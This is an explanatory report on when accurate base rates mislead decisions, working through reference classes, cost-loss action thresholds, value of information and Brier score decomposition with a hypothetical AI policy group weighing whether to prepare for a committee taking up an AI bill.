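# When accurate base rates are the wrong input for AI policy decisions

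## What base rates are and why forecasters start from them

A base rate is the share of cases in a group in which an event happened. If 3 of every 100 houses in a town flooded in the past decade, the base rate of flooding there is 3%. Insurers use base rates to set premiums, and people who work on AI policy use them to guess whether a bill will advance or whether a serious AI incident will occur next year. A base rate can be correct for the group and still mislead someone deciding about one member of it, such as the owner of a house beside the river, which is more likely to flood than the average house in town.

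Suppose a small AI policy group in Washington is deciding whether to prepare in case a congressional committee takes up an AI bill that has been referred to it. The committee's chairman decides which bills it takes up. If he chooses this one, the group will want testimony and draft amendments ready, but preparing them would take several weeks that it could spend on something else. The group knows only that few bills get that far.

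The low rate may be a reason not to. But a chairman chooses which bills advance rather than drawing them at random, and this chairman may have already decided whether to advance this bill.

### The terms

Suppose committees took up 5 of every 100 bills sent to them over the past ten years (an invented figure). The base rate is then 5%. The *reference class*, the group of cases used to calculate the base rate, is every bill that went to a committee in those years. Counting only the bills that went to this chairman would give a different reference class and probably a different rate. Choosing between the two classes is a separate problem.

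An *outside view* is an estimate based on the record of similar cases, ignoring the details of this one. Here it is 5%, which someone could estimate without reading the bill. An *inside view* is an estimate based on the details of the case at hand. The chairman has praised the bill, his staff have asked for comments on it, and four months of the session remain, so the inside view is perhaps 60%.

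*Case probability* is the probability of an event given what one knows about the particular case. It can equal the base rate, as in the first of two examples from Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* If 5% of a population has red hair and you pick a person at random, the chance of picking a redhead is 5%, because you know nothing else about the person. In the second example, North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of past years (the number is arbitrary). Beck, a professional forecaster, thinks 5% is a sensible starting point for next year but sees no basis for calling it the real probability of a test. A government has political reasons for testing or not testing, and an analyst who follows those reasons might end up far from 5%. Predicting what a committee chairman will do is much more like predicting the missile test than predicting the hair color.

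*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 200 events is well calibrated at that level if about 20 of them happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, so it can't be done for a single bill. Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. A forecaster who gave every bill a 5% chance would be very well calibrated for as long as the base rate stayed at 5%, but could not tell one bill from another. Forecasters call the ability to separate more likely events from less likely ones *resolution*.

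### Why forecasters start from the base rate

If a base rate leaves out so much, why begin with it? Mostly because people who begin anywhere else tend to forget it.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that the descriptions were of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

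The mix should have mattered a great deal. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a man is an engineer after one reads his description are

O = Q × R

where Q is the odds before reading (30/70 or 70/30) and R is the likelihood ratio: how probable such a description is for an engineer, divided by how probable it is for a lawyer. Both groups read the same text, so R is the same for both and cancels when one compares them. The odds in the second group should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times, those in the first. A man whom the first group puts at 50% should get about 84% from the second. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%.

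One description, of a man called Dick, said he was 30, married, able and well liked, none of which bore on his profession. The right answer was 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer in both was 50%. When the same people judged a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. So they understood base rates, but ignored them when given a few worthless details.

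How general this neglect is remains debatable. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, returned to the engineers and lawyers problem and asked whether people generally neglect base rates or whether it depends on how they represent the problem, particularly whether they see it as random sampling. Even if it does depend on this, policy analysts have little to remind them that a base rate exists, because they don't see bills being drawn at random.

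The second piece of evidence is the "planning fallacy", people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take, even when they have overrun many times before. Kahneman and Tversky named it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. Their explanation is partly arithmetical. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, the workers do not strike, the weather holds and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers the mishaps one by one does not notice this combined risk. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last instead of listing mishaps, which they called the external approach. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) calls the opposite approach the "inside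 view" and describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat each problem as unique.

Kahneman made this mistake himself on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel (retold in Flyvbjerg 2006, *From Nobel Prize to project management*). The members wrote down how long they needed, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40% had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. This is one anecdote, and people retell it because it came out so neatly. Still, the expert already knew how similar teams had fared and relied on a less accurate estimate until a colleague asked about them.

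Ignoring the details can also help for another reason. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2022) points out that the outcomes of past projects already reflect whatever went wrong with them, including problems no planner would have thought to list. A count of old bills likewise reflects any budget fights that took up the committee's calendar and any sponsors who lost interest, without anyone having to foresee them.

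Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, has the largest dataset. In his 2006 paper, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, and forecasts did not improve over the seventy years the data cover. Most of the errors were underestimates, whereas bad data or crude models would have produced errors in both directions. Flyvbjerg attributes the pattern to optimism and to planners who skew their figures to win approval. His remedy, reference class forecasting, is to collect similar finished projects, work out the distribution of their overruns, and place the new project in that distribution.

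The first practical use came in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Planners had estimated a cost of £320 million. *Survival of the Unfittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) describes how the estimate was raised based on the record of past overruns. The new figure depended on how much risk of going over budget the Scottish Parliament would accept: £400 million for a 20% risk, or £357 million for a 50% risk.

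The spread around these averages is very wide. For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation is 62.4 percentage points, nearly twice the average overrun. A planner who added 33.8% to the estimate for every bridge would be about right on average but badly wrong about many individual bridges. It is also unclear how well the method works once governments adopt it. Britain made it compulsory for major projects in 2003, and Park, in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, asks whether a technique first developed to correct honest mistakes has worked in a public sector where many of the errors may be deliberate.

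Forecasting tournaments come closest to what a policy group does. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a contest in which teams put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions, months to a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts from thousands of volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, collects the results. Volunteers who had taken an hour's training recorded which parts of it they used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes (or reference classes) had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next best technique. A Brier score measures the squared gap between the probability and what happened, so lower is better.

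That difference is large, but it is a correlation. The volunteers labelled their own forecasts, and questions with an obvious comparison class may just be easier. AI Impacts also lists fifteen things associated with good forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. Domain expertise is sixth and use of the outside view is twelfth. Nobody in this literature recommends stopping at the base rate. Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then cautiously adjusting it with the inside view, which fits the AI Impacts ranking fairly well.

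The evidence also has a limited range. Tetlock found in earlier work that the accuracy of expert predictions fell toward chance about five years out. Flyvbjerg concedes that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record, and that a reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. A committee's decision this session is well within range because the committee has a track record, even if the bill's subject is new, while an AI catastrophe has no comparable record.

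### What "outside view" has come to mean

Two years after summarising the tournament evidence, Kokotajlo turned against the term "outside view". His post on the forum LessWrong, *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021), starts from a remark someone had made to him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The person argued that one had to rely on outside-view considerations because no one had ever seen AGI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

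He then listed what he had heard people call the outside view. The list included reference classes, but also extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, averaging several methods, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines was on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. His main worry was that people give all these methods the credit that reference classes have earned. No tournament data supports, for example, lengthening a forecast by feel to correct for the enthusiasm of one's friends. Kokotajlo advised dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead.

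Writers on AI risk were still linking to the post in 2026, but not everyone accepted its advice. In a later review beneath the post, one reader called it well written but rejected its main point, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and that those words are still worth having. The reviewer reported that remembering to take the outside view, in a broad sense, often led to better predictions, and would have settled for asking people to say more exactly what they mean. Kokotajlo found that milder version "very sensible" but stood by the stronger one. Another reader had kept using both terms because they distinguish between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms to work out what causes what.

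The disagreement is over whether the things on each list share anything relevant to accuracy. Kokotajlo says there is no good evidence that they do. His critics say the distinction helps them keep track of an argument, which could be true even if he is right. His complaint is the one that matters for deciding what to do about a bill, because the results on engineers, railways and comparison classes all concern proportions in a group of cases. This report therefore uses "outside view" only in its narrow sense of an estimate from the record of a reference class. A lobbyist who says that the bill will fail on the outside view should be able to say which past bills they have in mind and how many of them passed.

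### Three ways to be let down

Suppose the policy group trusts the 5% and prepares nothing, and then the chairman takes up the bill. At least three things could have happened, and people tend to confuse them. The figures in these examples are invented.

An accurate base rate can hide important differences between cases. Of 100 past bills, 10 had the chairman's backing and 90 did not. Committees took up 5 of the 10 and none of the 90. The 5% base rate is correct, but no bill had a 5% chance. A bill with the chairman's backing had a chance nearer 50%, and any other bill's chance was close to zero. A class whose members have widely different case probabilities is a mixed class. Comparing forecasts with outcomes will not expose the problem, because if next year's bills are the same mixture, the rate will come out at 5% again.

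A base rate can also mislead because conditions have changed since the period it describes. Suppose a committee took up 2 of its last 40 AI bills, then 12 of the next 40 after gaining a new chairman who cared about the subject. The old rate was accurate for the earlier bills but was no longer a good guide to the later ones. Beck gives a real example from American inflation. Early in the pandemic, a forecaster could have noted that inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, or in none of the previous 30. Either count would have misled, because almost none of those years contained anything like a global pandemic. Beck admits to having stuck too closely to base rates at the time.

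Or the forecast may simply have been wrong. An analyst takes a chairman's warm speech about AI for a promise and puts 95% on each of the 20 AI bills before him. He takes up three. This is bad judgment about a person, and it has nothing to do with base rates, accurate or otherwise. (The group's own 5% could be wrong in an equally dull way, if someone had miscounted.)

An analyst can usually tell these apart by going back to the old cases. If something knowable at the time, such as the chairman's backing, separates the old bills into likely and unlikely ones, the rate averaged together bills with different chances. If only the date separates them, conditions changed. If nothing separates them and the count was right, the 5% was a fair estimate and the group had bad luck. This report is about the first case, where the rate is accurate but hides a difference. It is the hardest of the three to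 catch because checking the number turns up no error.

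## Testing whether the base rate can settle the decision

A base rate that hides differences between cases does harm only if knowing those differences would change what someone does. One chairman may have a 1% chance of taking up a bill and another a 4% chance, but a group that prepares only for chances above 10% will treat them the same. So the analyst should work out what probability would change the decision before asking how much the cases vary.

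### Finding the action threshold

Meteorologists have a simple model for this, because the people who use their forecasts must decide whether to protect themselves against weather that may never come. The *cost-loss model* goes back to Anders Ångström in 1922, and Allan Murphy of Oregon State University did much to develop it. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives its main rule in a few lines. A road crew can grit a road tonight at cost C. If it stays at home and ice forms, it suffers a loss L, and if no ice forms it loses nothing. Take only the nights on which the probability of ice is q. Gritting costs C on every one of them. Staying at home costs L on a share q of them, or qL on average. Gritting is therefore the cheaper policy whenever

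q > C / L

The ratio on the right is the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting is worthwhile. It depends on the user, not the weather, so two people with the same forecast can both be right even if only one of them acts.

The policy group will find it easier to count gains than losses. Let B be the benefit of being ready rather than unprepared if the chairman takes up the bill, and let p be the case probability. Preparing gains pB − C on average, which is positive when p is greater than C/B. This is the same as the road crew's rule, because the benefit of being ready is the loss avoided.

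Suppose the group follows twenty committees in Congress and state legislatures, each with one AI bill before it. Preparing for a bill takes 10 units of staff time. Being ready is worth 100 units if the chairman takes up the bill, and nothing if he does not. The threshold for preparing is therefore 10/100, or 10%. If the group knows only that chairmen take up 5% of such bills, it should prepare for none of them. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes the same strategy for someone who knows only how often a type of weather occurs: always protect against it if the base rate is above the threshold, and never if it is below.

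The group can count the 10 units fairly easily, but the 100 are harder to count. Richardson describes a way around this without putting a price on anything. The group can offer its director a hypothetical choice between preparing and running a stated risk of being caught unprepared. At a risk of 1% she would probably take her chances, and at 50% she would prepare. The risk at which she cannot decide is her threshold.

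Real thresholds are often low. Richardson lists the few cost-loss ratios that researchers had estimated: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Someone with a threshold of 3% should often protect against things that probably won't happen. So even if a bill will probably die in committee, that may be a poor reason to do nothing about it.

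Two complications change the threshold but not the rule. First, preparation may not prevent the whole loss. If the group would lose 150 unprepared and 50 even with its testimony ready, the ratio should use only the 100 that preparation can save. Second, people may dislike large losses more than the averages imply. Richardson thinks most users of forecasts are probably risk-averse in this way, and such users should act at a lower probability than C/L.

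The rule also assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the cost-loss model to evaluate a system for predicting ice on roads. It sets the threshold equal to the cost-loss ratio only for a perfectly calibrated forecast. For the real system, the researchers tried a range of thresholds at each ratio and reported the value at the best one, which is the highest value a user could have obtained. An analyst whose "10%" events happen 3% of the time should correct the figure before comparing it with any threshold.

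### What it is worth to tell the cases apart

Now suppose the twenty chairmen differ. One has promised AI legislation all year and has a 62% chance of taking up the bill before him. The other nineteen each have a 2% chance. The average is (0.62 + 19 × 0.02)/20, or 5%, so the base rate is still correct.

If the group prepares for none of the bills, it gains nothing. If it prepares for all twenty, it spends 200 and expects to get back 20 × 0.05 × 100 = 100, for a loss of 100. If it prepares only for the chairman's bill, at 62%, it spends 10 and expects to get back 62, for a gain of 52. The base rate was enough to rule out preparing for every bill, but the group could not use it to find the one worth preparing for.

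The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. Here it is

E[max(0, pB − C)] − max(0, E[p]B − C)

where E means the average over the twenty chairmen. In the first term the group looks at each chairman's probability and then prepares or does not, whichever is better. In the second it makes one choice for all of them on the strength of the average. The first term is 52/20 = 2.6 and the second is 0, because 5 − 10 is negative and the group would rather do nothing. Knowing each chairman's probability is therefore worth 2.6 units per chairman.

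For comparison, a group with perfect foresight would prepare only for the bills that chairmen were going to take up. It would gain 90 on 5% of bills, or 4.5 per chairman, so a group using the case probabilities gains about 58% as much. Meteorologists score forecasts on this scale, with 0 for the base rate and 1 for perfect foresight. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on an AI weather-forecasting system, uses it to show how much the system's forecasts would help users with different thresholds.

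The value of telling the chairmen apart depends heavily on the cost of preparing. The table keeps the benefit at 100, varies the cost, and gives all gains per chairman.

| Cost of preparing | Threshold | Best choice on the base rate alone | Best choice knowing each chairman | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | all twenty: 4.00 | all twenty: 4.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 3% | all twenty: 2.00 | only the one: 2.95 | 0.95 |
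| 5 | 5% | all or none: 0 | only the one: 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 10% | none: 0 | only the one: 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 30 | 30% | none: 0 | only the one: 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 70 | 70% | none: 0 | none: 0 | 0 |

At a cost of 3, relying on the base rate leads to the opposite error. The base rate is above the threshold, so the group prepares for all twenty and wastes its effort on nineteen. Information is most valuable when the threshold equals the base rate, because someone who knows only the base rate then has no reason to prefer acting to not acting. Richardson shows that the same is true of weather forecasts. When the base rate is far from the threshold, only an unusual case will change the decision.

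The table also shows that the group needs only a rough estimate of what being ready is worth. If it were worth anything from 50 to 200, with the cost still at 10, the threshold would lie between 20% and 5%. At any threshold in that range, the group should prepare for the 62% chairman and ignore the others.

No entry in the last column is negative. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, none ever will be, because someone offered free evidence should expect to do at least as well by looking at it before acting. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Before looking, a person picks the action that is best on average over everything the evidence might show. After looking, they pick the best action for what it did show, and the earlier choice is still available. The average of the best results for each possible finding cannot be lower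 than the best average result from a single action. The two averages are equal only if one action is best whatever the evidence shows, as in the top and bottom rows of the table.

Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, and Leonard Savage did so in 1954. Torsell focuses on a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, whose version is the closest to the problem of reference classes. A card drawn from a full pack lies face down on a table, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then one notices a mark on its back, and knows that only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both figures are correct for the class they describe, but Hosiasson argues for using the second because a gambler who can tell the narrower classes apart can choose the best bet for each, and can always fall back on the bet that suited the whole pack.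 Over many bets, the gambler will do at least as well as she would using only the figure for the whole pack, provided that the frequencies in each class match her probabilities.

The 2.6 per chairman depends on the 62% being right. If the policy group has overrated the keen chairman and his true probability is 8%, preparing loses 2 on average instead of gaining 52. This can happen despite Good's theorem, which concerns what a person should expect, by their own probabilities, before they look. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good result on any one occasion. Even if the 62% is correct, the group loses its 10 units 38% of the time.

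The theorem also assumes that the evidence is free, that the person wants to maximise expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability), and that the facts in question are outside the person's control. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) expresses this last condition as independence between acts and states, and adds two more. The person must be dynamically consistent, meaning roughly that they will later carry out the plan that looks best now. Their starting probabilities must also obey the usual rules, including over infinitely many possibilities, though the infinite case doesn't matter with twenty chairmen.

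Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in politics. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* notes that in games, where one player's actions can alter the probabilities of what happens, extra information can lower expected utility. A call to a chairman's office might remind him of a bill he had forgotten, or alert the bill's opponents. If so, the group has changed the probability by trying to find it out, and the formula above no longer gives the value of the call.

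The formula can also overstate what an inquiry will add, because it compares knowing the case probabilities with knowing only the base rate, and the group may already know more than the base rate. Siegert makes this point about weather forecasts in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, arguing that the long-run average is often a poor standard of comparison because it is easy to improve on. In his example, European summer temperatures had been rising, and a simple forecast from the previous summer's temperature beat the long-run average. The information content of an elaborate seasonal forecast fell by nearly half when measured against that simple forecast instead of the average. Likewise, if the keen chairman has already announced his plans in the newspapers, a week of inquiries that ends by picking him out has added almost nothing.

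### How mixed the class is

The example supplied the chances, 62% and 2%. A real analyst has only a list of past bills and their outcomes, and must estimate from it how much the chances differed. Murphy published a way to measure this in 1973, by splitting the Brier score into parts.

Score each bill 1 if the chairman takes it up and 0 if he does not. With a base rate of 5%, the variance of these scores is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. That is also the Brier score that a forecaster can expect from giving every bill 5%. Murphy showed that for any set of forecasts

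Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the variance just calculated, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same bills. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster stated and the frequencies that followed, so lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between the overall base rate and the frequency of the event in each group of bills that the forecaster gave the same probability. A forecaster who gives every bill the base rate has only one group, so their resolution is zero.

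Someone who knew each chairman's probability would put one chairman 57 points above the base rate and the other nineteen 3 points below it. The resolution is (0.57² + 19 × 0.03²)/20 = 0.0171, so their expected Brier score is 0.0475 − 0.0171 = 0.0304. Differences between the chairmen therefore account for 36% of the variance. The other 64% remains even for someone who knows every probability, because nobody can tell whether the 62% chairman will act this time or whether any of the others will.

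With real records, the analyst can divide the old bills by a feature such as the chairman's backing and compare the rates. The groups need to be large enough, because if each held only one bill, every rate would be 0% or 100%, and the differences between groups would seem to account for all of the variance. Siegert cites the same problem with weather forecasts that use almost as many different probabilities as there are days to check. Choosing the feature before looking at the outcomes is safer. Even then, a small difference between the rates shows only that this feature does not separate the bills, though another feature might.

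A calibration check cannot replace this work, because an uninformative forecast can pass it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hundred cardinals meeting to choose a pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. One in a hundred becomes pope, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has given no information about which cardinal is more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her forecast is clearly more useful, even though her calibration looks worse because one in five of her 10% candidates won and none of her 0.5% candidates did.

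In Murphy's formula, the second forecaster's miscalibration adds about 0.0005 to her Brier score, and her resolution subtracts 0.0019. Her score is 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the forecaster who gave everyone 1%. Some of her apparent miscalibration comes from scoring only one election. If each front-runner really has a 10% chance, one of the five will win in half of such elections, so over many elections the 10% forecasts would look about right.

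Miscalibration is also often easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about how to check weather forecasts, point out that statistical methods can correct a forecast's reliability afterwards but can't improve its resolution. Suppose an analyst gives the keen chairman 90% and each of the others 6%. Both figures are too high, but someone who has her track record can correct them to 62% and 2%. Even without the correction, the group would make the right choices and earn its 52 units, because her figures fall on the correct sides of the 10% threshold. Correction would not help a colleague who gave all twenty chairmen 5%, because his figures don't distinguish the keen chairman from the others.

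Professional forecasters can also be well calibrated but have poor resolution. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, examined forecasts of inflation and economic growth from a long-running American survey of professional forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration. But the forecasts for the next quarter were far less accurate than those for the current one, and Pohle traced the drop to a loss of resolution. He argues that several standard tests of forecasts examine only some form of calibration, so they don't measure how much information the forecasts contain.

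Brier scores can mislead when a test mixes rare events, such as bills leaving committee, with more common ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with fifty questions about events that happen 5% of the time and fifty about events that happen half the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others averages 0.125. Another, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at predicting the others, averages about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although the policy group would much rather hire the first. An analyst comparing forecasters for work on AI bills should therefore score them on AI bills, or at least on events of similar rarity.

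### Where the differences fall

Resolution measures how mixed a class is, but not whether the mixture matters for the group's decision, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. With a preparation cost of 70, the twenty chairmen have the same resolution as before, 0.0171, but telling them apart is worth nothing. Telling chairmen apart can also be valuable when resolution is low. Suppose half the chairmen in another class have an 8% chance and half have 12%. The resolution is only 0.0004, about one forty-third as much. But the group's 10% threshold falls between the two halves, so telling them apart is worth 1 unit per chairman, more than a third of the 2.6 it got from the far more varied class.

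*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of how people learn to judge medical images, includes an example of two systems that are both perfectly calibrated and have the same resolution, 1/12. Half of the images show a possibly cancerous type of blood cell, and each system estimates the probability that a given image does. System A gives a sixth of the images 0%, another sixth 100%, and the remaining two thirds 50%. System B gives half the images about 21% and the other half about 79%.

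Suppose intervening is worth 100 if the cell is there, as in the policy example. If intervening costs 25, the threshold is 25%, and a clinic gains an average of 29.2 per image with system A and 26.9 with system B. If intervening costs 50, system B does better, with an average gain of 14.4 per image compared with 8.3 for system A.

If intervening costs 25, a clinic with neither system would intervene on every image, since the base rate is 50%, and gain an average of 25 per image. A system can improve on this only by identifying images that are safe to leave alone. System A identifies a sixth of the images as certainly safe, and the clinic saves the full 25 on each. System B places many more images below the threshold for intervening, but their probability is still 21%, so leaving them alone saves less than 4 each. If intervening costs 50, the base rate gives the clinic no reason to prefer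 either action, so any change in an image's probability helps. System B changes the probability for every image, while System A leaves two thirds of them at 50%.

Weather forecasts show the same effect on a larger scale. Murphy proved in 1966 that if users' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the Brier skill score (the share of the variance that a calibrated forecast explains) would equal the share of the possible savings that users would make between them. But real users' thresholds are not spread evenly. Richardson studied five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 20 millimetres of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time. The skill score was 0.06, which looks close to useless, yet the users who benefited most, all of whom had low thresholds, got about 60% of what perfect foresight would have been worth to them. AI policy groups often face rare events and low thresholds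 too, so they should not dismiss a source of information because its overall score is poor.

The threshold doesn't affect the ranking in one case, when one set of groups is made by dividing another set further. The finer division is then at least as good for every user, which is Hosiasson's result again. Suppose that of the nineteen chairmen at 2%, one is really at 20% and eighteen are at 1%. The average is still 2%, but the group can now prepare for a second bill, at a further expected gain of 10. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes the general condition, named after the statistician David Blackwell: one calibrated set of forecasts is at least as good as another at every threshold only if its probabilities have the same average and are more spread out in a particular sense. Two different ways of sorting bills, say by the chairman's enthusiasm and by the sponsor's seniority,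 may well not meet that condition, and the analyst then has to compare them at the group's actual threshold.

### When the base rate is enough

The decision is simplest when every case probability falls on the same side of the threshold. A group that could prepare at a cost of 1 should do so for all twenty chairmen, and a group that would have to pay 70 should do so for none. Neither group needs to know which chairman is which. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026), a paper on choosing laboratory measurements, includes a proof that information has no value when one action is best in every possible state.

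The group can often check this without estimating all twenty probabilities. If the base rate is below the 10% threshold, it can ask whether even the most promising chairman could be above 10%. If the base rate is above the threshold, it can ask whether even the least promising one could be below it. The number of exceptions is also limited, because the chairmen's probabilities must average to the base rate. With a base rate of 5%, at most half the chairmen can be at 10% or above. That limit is loose, but it gets tighter as events get rarer. With a base rate of 0.1%, at most one case in a hundred can reach 10%.

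The base rate is also enough when nobody can tell the cases apart before the decision is due. Suppose the group must hire its experts in December, and the twenty legislatures name their committee chairmen in January. The chairmen will differ, but in December each committee has a 5% chance as far as anyone knows, and the group should decide on that basis. Once the chairmen are named, 5% is no longer the best estimate for any one committee, and the group should reconsider its decision if it can still change its plans.

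Sometimes one action has to cover the whole class. Suppose the group can't prepare for each bill separately, and can only decide whether to write one general briefing for all twenty committees at a cost of 60. If the briefing is worth 100 each time a chairman takes up a bill, the expected benefit is 20 × 0.05 × 100 = 100, so the group should write it. Learning that nearly two thirds of this benefit comes from one chairman would not change the decision. An insurer who must charge every house in a town the same premium is in a similar position, as long as the same houses stay insured.

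This works only if the payoff depends solely on the average. Suppose instead that the briefing is worth 100 in total if at least one chairman acts, and no more if several do. If the chairmen decide independently and each has a 5% chance of acting, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one has a 62% chance and the other nineteen have a 2% chance each, it is 1 − 0.38 × 0.98¹⁹, or 74%. The base rate is 5% in both cases, but if the briefing costs 70, the group should write it only for the mixed class, even though it is making a single decision about all twenty.

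Last, the inquiries may use up more than they gain. Learning all twenty case probabilities would gain the group 52 units. If a reliable inquiry takes 3 units per chairman, the group would use 60, so it would do better to trust the 5% base rate and prepare for nobody. At 1 unit each, it would use 20 and come out 32 ahead. Delay can also reduce the gain. If being ready is worth only 70 by the time the inquiries finish, preparing for the keen chairman gains 0.62 × 70 − 10 = 33.4, which leaves 13.4 after subtracting the 20 units used on inquiries.

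The group can't know the information is worth 52 until it has it, but it can work out an upper limit beforehand. No inquiry can be worth more than perfect foresight, which is worth 4.5 per chairman here. When the base rate is below the threshold, that limit is always the base rate multiplied by B − C. An inquiry that costs more than this is not worth making, however mixed the class is. One that costs much less is worth considering, and the group need not question all twenty chairmen equally. Reading their public statements for a morning might be enough to identify the two or three worth telephoning.

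## Moving from the base rate to the case at hand

If one chairman might be above the action threshold while the others are below it, the policy group needs an estimate for him in particular. It has to choose which past cases to use for the base rate, then decide how far to adjust that rate once it learns something about him.

### One bill belongs to many classes

The bill before the committee is an AI bill, but it also comes from a junior member, was introduced in an election year and went to this chairman. Committees take up a different share of bills in each of these categories, so the group could start from any of several accurate base rates. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Beck traces it back at least to 1876, when John Venn pointed out that anything has an indefinite number of properties and so might belong to an indefinite number of classes. Venn preferred narrow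 classes to broad ones, but warned that narrowing a class too far leaves too few cases to count.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His advice doesn't settle which class to use when a case belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with a version of an old legal puzzle. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. The crowd includes 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Reichenbach thought that such cases had no formal solution and that one could only find out more about people who belong to both classes.

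These figures show that Alfred paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. Real cases are seldom this neat, but it can be worth combining the counts before choosing between them.

Sometimes a better reference class is obvious. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, who was one of the few black members of a Washington club where most of the attendants were black. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. She may have been right that most black people at the club were attendants, but every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not.

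Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects accounts of probability that don't rely on frequencies, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. He suggests regarding every probability as conditional. The bill then has one probability of advancing given that it is an AI bill and another given that it went to this chairman, and the two don't contradict each other. But the group still has to decide which one to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

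### What an individual risk can mean

In *On Individual Risk* (2018), the statistician Philip Dawid asks how to interpret "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next year. An insurer would find people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and a few other things, and use their death rate. Dawid thinks this is useful, but the figure depends on which characteristics the insurer picked, and it ignores anything else the insurer knows about Sam. Adding more characteristics need not bring the figure closer to a true value, and eventually nobody except Sam himself would match.

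Another of Dawid's examples is closer to the chairman's case. Karl is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Both estimates are defensible, but they will usually differ because they use different information. Similarly, the policy group could count what this chairman did with other bills or what other chairmen did with bills like this one. Ideally it would use both records to work out how willing this chairman is and how difficult this kind of bill is. Dawid says this is possible in principle but very hard to do.

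He concludes that an individual risk is always relative to some body of information. A weather forecaster's probabilities are right, relative to what she knows, if they match the frequency of rain in every subset of days that someone could pick out using that knowledge, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. If two forecasters have the same information and both meet this standard, their probabilities must converge in the long run. A forecaster with more information will give different probabilities, but hers will average 40% over the days to which a less informed colleague gives 40%.

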